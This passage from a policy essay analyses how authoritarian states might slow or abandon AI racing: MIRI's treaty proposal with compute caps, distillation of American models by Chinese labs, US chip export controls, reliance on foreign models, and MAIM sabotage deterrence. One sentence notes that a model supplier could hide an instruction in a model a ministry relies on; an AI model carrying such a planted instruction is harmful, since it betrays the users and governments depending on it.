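### A full treaty proposal

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long argued that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. In November 2025 its researchers Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the proposed agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until states could pursue it safely.

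The main rules concern compute:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Developers may carry out training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations if they declare them and accept monitoring.
- Owners must register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors can monitor it.
- The coalition tracks new chips from the factory onwards.

The cap is very low. DeepSeek's December 2024 model took more than three times as many operations as the cap allows. Sixteen H100s, at the same 40 per cent efficiency, would need about five years to reach the cap, which is why smaller groups of chips can go unregistered.

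A low cap prevents more training runs, but it is easier to break in secret. If China hid 6,600 H100s (1 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of its smuggled chips), it could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in less than five days. The chips would use about nine megawatts, no more than many factories use. The argument that compute is hard to hide therefore applies much better to a secret attempt to match the frontier than to a small breach of MIRI's limit. A small breach would also matter less, unless the cheater had found a much better way to train.

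The proposal's other weakness is that better methods would let developers do more with the same compute. If the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a training run at the cap would, after three years, achieve what 2.7 × 10^25 operations achieve today. The treaty would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Verifying that ban would be far harder than counting chips, because a few people with a blackboard can do some of the research. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would have been sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written, but accept that further progress could make it less effective and that the political will did not exist.

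#### What members would get

States that joined would keep the AI applications they already had and could go on using chips under monitoring. They would also have a way to check that their rivals had stopped. States that stayed out would lose access to chips and could face sanctions or, if they came close to building superintelligence, sabotage or military attack.

For China's rulers, the main benefit of the offer would be removing the danger that the United States wins. Both countries would have the same training cap, so the American lead in new models would stop growing, although the United States would still have more chips to run existing models. The Chinese police could keep their facial recognition and censorship tools. The rule that chips must be kept in registered data centres would even strengthen the government's control over private companies. Baker and colleagues warn that verification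 needs safeguards against this kind of abuse.

The party would have to accept foreign inspectors and give up models that might bring growth and military strength. That would be a bad deal for a leadership that doubted the danger of superintelligence, because it would be making immediate concessions to prevent something it did not expect to happen.

Other authoritarian states would weigh the offer differently. The Gulf monarchies could hardly refuse, since they depend on American chips. Russia and Iran would give up little, because neither is close to the frontier, and they would gain a limit on American power. North Korea would also give up little in AI, but it would be among the least willing to admit inspectors.

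The threat of attack might deter a small state from hosting a secret project, but it would not deter China or the United States, because both have nuclear weapons and neither could safely bomb the other's data centres. If one of them cheated, the other's main response would be to start racing again.

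## Withdrawing or staying behind without an agreement

An authoritarian government can stay behind in AI without signing an agreement or accepting inspections. It can copy the leader's models or depend on a supplier for them. Foreign export controls may deny it the chips it would need to compete. It could also threaten to sabotage a rival's project instead of trying to match it. A state that lacks chips has not strictly withdrawn, because it did not choose to slow down, but it may decide that catching up is no longer worthwhile.

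### Following the leader cheaply

A follower can save much work through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents that describe the practice. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to improve an Alibaba model. The team had to pay for each answer only once, even if it reused the answer in training.

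The US government objects to companies distilling American models on a huge scale through accounts they are not supposed to have. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies allege that the companies reached those models through "transfer stations", a grey market of resellers that disguise where requests come from, and that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They believe that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

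The agencies say DeepSeek distilled the models on their list between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek kept updating its models that year, so the agencies may have the period wrong and still be right that it copied those models.

American officials had already raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitment. The defence is partly sound, because distillation is legal and common, and American companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. However, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors, and the Chinese side did not address disguised accounts in its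 reply. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but do not tell companies to copy American models.

*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers who have also built products on Chinese open-weight models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission thinks Chinese developers are speeding up both foreign adoption of their models and their own improvement by publishing details of the models and charging much less than American companies. A state in second place can therefore still gain users and influence.

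#### How much copying narrows the gap

A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered as much.

Nobody can yet measure how much copying has helped Chinese models. According to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a proper test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores do not help much, because Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which may be the easiest skills to copy but are also the ones that a company short of money would work on first. CNAS, which wants tougher countermeasures, instead infers a benefit from the companies' effort. DeepSeek, Moonshot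 and MiniMax reportedly had over 16 million exchanges with Claude, worth an estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is at least 23 times as much text as DeepSeek is thought to have used for one important stage of R1's training. Competitive companies would be unlikely to collect so much data without some benefit, though the volume is a poor guide to how much they gained.

Epoch AI cautiously estimates that distillation could make a developer's compute go several times further, but probably not ten times, which is roughly the advantage that the leading American companies have. A rough calculation turns this into months. Suppose the compute used to train the best models grows 4.5-fold a year, close to its recent pace. A rival with a tenth as much compute would be behind by

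log 10 / log 4.5 = 1.5 years, or about 18 months.

If distillation made the rival's compute four times as effective, the remaining gap would be 2.5-fold, or a lag of about seven months. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. This match is weak evidence that distillation has narrowed the gap, because the figure of four is a guess and better engineering could have had the same effect. Still, it suggests that the lag could grow considerably if American companies stopped the distillation.

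#### Why a follower needs someone to follow

Epoch AI points out that copying mainly helps a developer catch up, and only original work could put it ahead. A leader can also make copying harder by keeping its best models for its own use or for chosen customers. The American agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so a Chinese developer may pay for training data that makes its model worse. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave China waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

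In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the AI capability China gets from its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models as research assistants. They want to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which today's lag does not measure.

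An example with invented numbers shows why the two differ. Suppose the American frontier advances 10 points a year, China is half a year (5 points) behind, and China's own research would produce only 3 points a year.

- If the Americans carry on and China can copy them, China also advances by 10 points a year.
- If the Americans carry on but block all copying, the gap widens by 7 points a year.
- If the Americans stop, China copies its way to the frontier and then advances by 3 points a year.

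In the last case, an American halt would slow Chinese progress by 70 per cent without the Chinese government having to decide anything. But it would also leave China ahead, and if its government had been content to follow, it would have to decide for the first time whether to lead.

A regime that stays behind the leaders gives up the newest cyber and research tools and some prestige, but keeps its engineers, its data centres and its control over the answers citizens get from domestic models. Two developments could lead it to rejoin a race. If AI began to do most AI research, a lag of a few months might grow until the regime could no longer catch up. And if American companies blocked copying of their models, China would have to fund the research behind discoveries that it now copies at little expense. A complete block would be difficult, because once one Chinese company has copied a capability,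 others can copy it from that company.

### Accepting access instead of capability

A government could go further by giving up its own attempt to reach the frontier and relying on models built by others. Its hospitals, offices and factories would still get much of the benefit. The Gulf monarchies have accepted something close to this by depending on American chips.

Rulers who regard the supplier as an enemy have good reason to refuse. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, because ZTE had broken the terms of a sanctions settlement. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had paid a $1 billion fine and replaced its board. American AI companies have since withheld models too. OpenAI blocked access to its developer services from China in July 2024,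 and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world.

A supplier that keeps the service running could still use it against the regime. It might see which questions officials ask, or hide an instruction in a model that a ministry relies on. It could also withhold the next version unless the regime releases prisoners. Getting access from a friendly government reduces these dangers but does not remove them. Russia can use Chinese models, but that gives Beijing another way to pressure Moscow.

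Open-weight models are the safest form of access because nobody can take back a model that a government has already downloaded, but later versions may not be open. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has moved towards closed releases and that Meta, once the leading American advocate of open models, has wavered. A country that gave up its own laboratories because free models were plentiful would depend on foreign companies' business decisions for newer ones.

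#### Guarantees

One answer is to make sharing part of a larger bargain. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together deny chips and other essential inputs to states that stayed out. Critics say such clubs divide the world into those who control the technology and those who receive it. An authoritarian government may also doubt that it could keep its place in a club led by democracies. O'Keefe and colleagues had earlier proposed a "windfall clause", a promise by AI companies to give away part of their profits if those profits exceeded a set share of the world economy. But the clause would bind companies, and a foreign ruler could do little to enforce it.

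A promise to share can still reduce the incentive to race, if the loser believes it. In the worked example of Roussel and colleagues' model, suppose that C = 1 and that the loser would normally get nothing. The winner now promises a share worth half as much as victory. If k is the laggard's estimate of the chance that the winner will keep its word, then

W = 1 − 0.5 × k.

The laggard joins a pause if W is at most 0.78, so k must be at least 44 per cent. Few governments would think a rival that likely to keep its promise once it had gained a decisive advantage and no longer needed anything from them. The promise is also made to the country, not its ruler, who may remember that Gaddafi was overthrown and killed after Libya disarmed.

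Nuclear fuel offers a precedent for stronger guarantees. In 1974 the Shah's government lent $1 billion to Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company based in France, and took a stake in it. After the 1979 revolution Iran cancelled its order, then changed its mind, but France refused to deliver. Iranian officials have cited the episode ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home. The International Atomic Energy Agency now keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose suppliers cut them off for political reasons.

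An AI reserve would be harder to run than a uranium one, because an AI model can fall well behind within a year, while uranium is still useful after ten years in storage. To protect its members, the reserve would need a copy of each new model soon after its completion, which would erase the leader's advantage. More modest guarantees would let the recipient keep chips on its own territory, hold shares in the supplier or run the model on computers that the supplier cannot reach. These measures would give a regime time to find another source, but would not keep it up to date for long.

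Access is therefore most attractive to regimes that already depend on the supplier for their security. Other regimes might give it up after seeing a supplier cut off even one distant country.

### Losing access to chips

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required companies to get a licence to sell chips above certain performance limits to China. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they apply to nearly every advanced AI chip. Related controls on manufacturing equipment make it harder for China to produce substitutes. Nvidia at first designed slower chips for China that stayed within the limits, but Washington changed the limits a year later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a trend towards tighter control that has advanced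 "in fits and starts".

Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries. BIS (2026) presented the rule that took effect on 19 November as a way to close this route. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule has several parts that make it hard to avoid, as Morrison Foerster explains:

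- The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed. That is about 760 Nvidia H100s.
- Data centres that work together over a network count as one, so an operator cannot simply spread a Chinese customer across several sites.
- The rule applies if a data centre changes its customers after it has bought the chips.
- Data centres that already provide this much power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future exports.
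- Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences for advanced chips, because Washington fears that these could end up in China. American-owned buyers can qualify for an exemption.

A Chinese firm with 760 H100s could do plenty of ordinary work but could not build a frontier model. At 40 per cent efficiency, the chips would need about 52 years to complete a training run on the scale of the largest in 2025.

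#### The effect on Moonshot and Z.ai

*US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the chips it trains its models on and prefers foreign providers. If it loses that access and its releases slow as it expects, Kimi K4 may not arrive until mid-2027. The Business Times reports that Z.ai's next flagship, a model of about three trillion parameters, may slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which is about a quarter the size. The company says a new design lets the smaller model perform as well as models with two to three trillion parameters.

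The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes an industry under pressure from both the chip rule and the campaign against distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warns that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. These are early forecasts. The accounts of Moonshot and Z.ai rest on unnamed sources, and a company that blames Washington for a delay may also be hiding its own mistakes. A nine-month lag would not be new, since the gap has, at times since 2023, been as long as 14 months.

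#### Whether controls slow China or strengthen it

Supporters of the controls can point to statements by Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. Tang Jie of Z.ai, quoted by Epoch AI, has said the gap with American AI may be widening.

Critics reply that controls give Chinese companies a guaranteed market for inferior chips and a reason to improve them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in four years. Huang is not neutral, because the controls reduce Nvidia's sales. But Beijing's behaviour supports part of the argument, because it shows that the government wants something besides as much compute as it can get. In September 2025, the Financial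 Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market.

China already wanted self-reliance before the export controls, and its "Made in China 2025" programme, which dates from 2015, aimed to replace most imported chips. The controls led private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent to share that goal, since they would otherwise have kept buying the best product. The scarcity of chips also pushed developers towards cheap open models that DW describes as "good enough", which Chinese businesses and government services now use widely.

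Both sides may be right about different periods. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because China cannot expand chip production fast enough, but it is much less sure about later years. The value of the controls depends on when AI becomes most dangerous or most decisive. Controls that set China back two years now but lead it to build a strong chip industry by 2035 would look wise if superintelligence arrived in 2029, but foolish if it arrived in 2040.

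Export controls on chips reduce a regime's ability to race without removing its motives. China still has its engineers, older chips and ambition, and the party can blame foreigners if progress disappoints. China would speed up again if the United States relaxed the controls, smugglers found new routes or Huawei's chips improved. Russia has no comparable chip industry, so it is much less likely to return to the race.

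### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state that cannot match a rival's AI project might still be able to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds on this idea a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time.

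Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state bidding for superintelligence would endanger every other country if it lost control of the system, and could dominate them if it kept control. Other states therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and their options escalate from spying to covert interference, open cyberattack and a physical strike. The state making the bid cannot easily protect itself. They estimate that a large underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Even then, spies and hackers could get in. Since each government knows that its rivals could wreck such a project before completion, none has much reason to start one.

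Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists, but that governments must maintain it. They argue that governments should make clear which projects they would attack, place large data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and let rivals see enough to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. Their model is the 1972 treaty in which Washington and Moscow limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades, and expect it to push states towards proper verification.

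#### What it offers a state that is behind

MAIM appeals to an authoritarian state that is behind in the race. It requires skilled spies and hackers, which China and Russia already have, and far fewer chips than a frontier programme. CNAS notes that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon has already gained access to critical American infrastructure. A state that is behind also loses less under MAIM than the leader does, because the leading project is the most likely to provoke an attack. MAIM also gives China some protection against an accident in an American project, which it could not get by stopping its own programme.

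Beijing would have to give up any secret bid, since Washington could sabotage that too. It could keep its police software, factory robots and existing models. It would not have to sign a treaty or protect whistleblowers, although American spies would watch its data centres more closely.

Hendrycks and colleagues would exclude some dictators from this position. Their strategy would keep advanced chips away from terrorists and "small pariah states" because, they argue, deterrence works only among rational governments. North Korea would presumably be among the states denied chips.

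#### Why it might fail

A state must decide to attack before it knows whether the project would succeed. Let H be the harm it would suffer if the rival succeeded, p the chance of success without interference, a the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and R the cost of the rival's retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile if

a × p × H > R.

If H is 100 and a is 50 per cent, sabotaging a project with a 10 per cent chance of success makes sense if retaliation would do less than 5 units of harm. When the chance of success reaches 80 per cent, that limit rises to 40. The threat of sabotage is therefore hard to believe early on and becomes credible only when little time is left for talks. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, leaders retaliate after an obvious attack.

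Progress towards superintelligence may begin without any visible sign. The same data centre can serve customers at one time of day and run automated AI research at another, and a software breakthrough might not require any new buildings. A government that acted on suspicion might therefore attack an ordinary business, but waiting for certainty could mean acting too late.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the threats could lead to military escalation. It adds that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. This problem could be worst for the state that is behind, because the leader's models can help it find and fix weaknesses in its own defences. Chinese models are also much worse than American ones at cyber operations. China's ability to sabotage an American project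 might therefore shrink as it fell further behind, leaving it to choose between accepting defeat and attacking a nuclear power.

Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined government. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have created, damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and later enriched more uranium than before. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put more money and people into a secret weapons programme. An angry government could likewise rebuild a damaged AI project with better security and give it full support.

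Authoritarian rule adds the danger of an attack based on faulty intelligence. The decision to attack would depend on reports about American laboratories, and officials who are afraid of their leader may report what the leader already believes. A personalist ruler would have few colleagues able to question the evidence.

China has fallen far behind the United States in compute, but it is not known to have attacked an American AI project to keep from falling behind. Its leaders may not believe that superintelligence is close, or they may fear retaliation too much to attack. Either explanation makes it doubtful that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already restrains any state.

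### How easily a regime could return, and at what risk

Rulers who fear for their survival will prefer a form of restraint they can abandon quickly. Following the frontrunner is the easiest to reverse, because the state's laboratories keep working and need only more chips and money to try to take the lead. A state that has relied on foreign models for years, by contrast, would first have to recruit researchers and build data centres.

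| Route | How quickly the regime could race again | Main danger to the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Following | Months, if it has enough chips | The leader blocks copying or pulls away |
| Relying on access | Years | The supplier cuts it off, spies on it or makes demands |
| Losing access to chips | Whenever supply returns, perhaps not for years | A hostile rival gains a lead that the regime cannot limit |
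| Threatening sabotage | At once, but nobody can undo an attack | Retaliation and war |

How risky each route is depends on the ruler. Access suits a Gulf monarch whose army already relies on American weapons and advisers, but it would leave the Chinese Communist Party dependent on the government it fears most. Following suits the party as long as the gap stays short and stable. Sabotage is the most dangerous choice for any regime, although a ruler who expects to lose power anyway might accept the risk.

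American policy on one route affects the appeal of the others. If Washington succeeded in blocking distillation, withholding America's best models and cutting off chips at the same time, China would fall further behind and have no easy way to recover. Its leaders might conclude that they could not catch up and ask for a negotiated limit, or they might decide that sabotage was their only remaining option.
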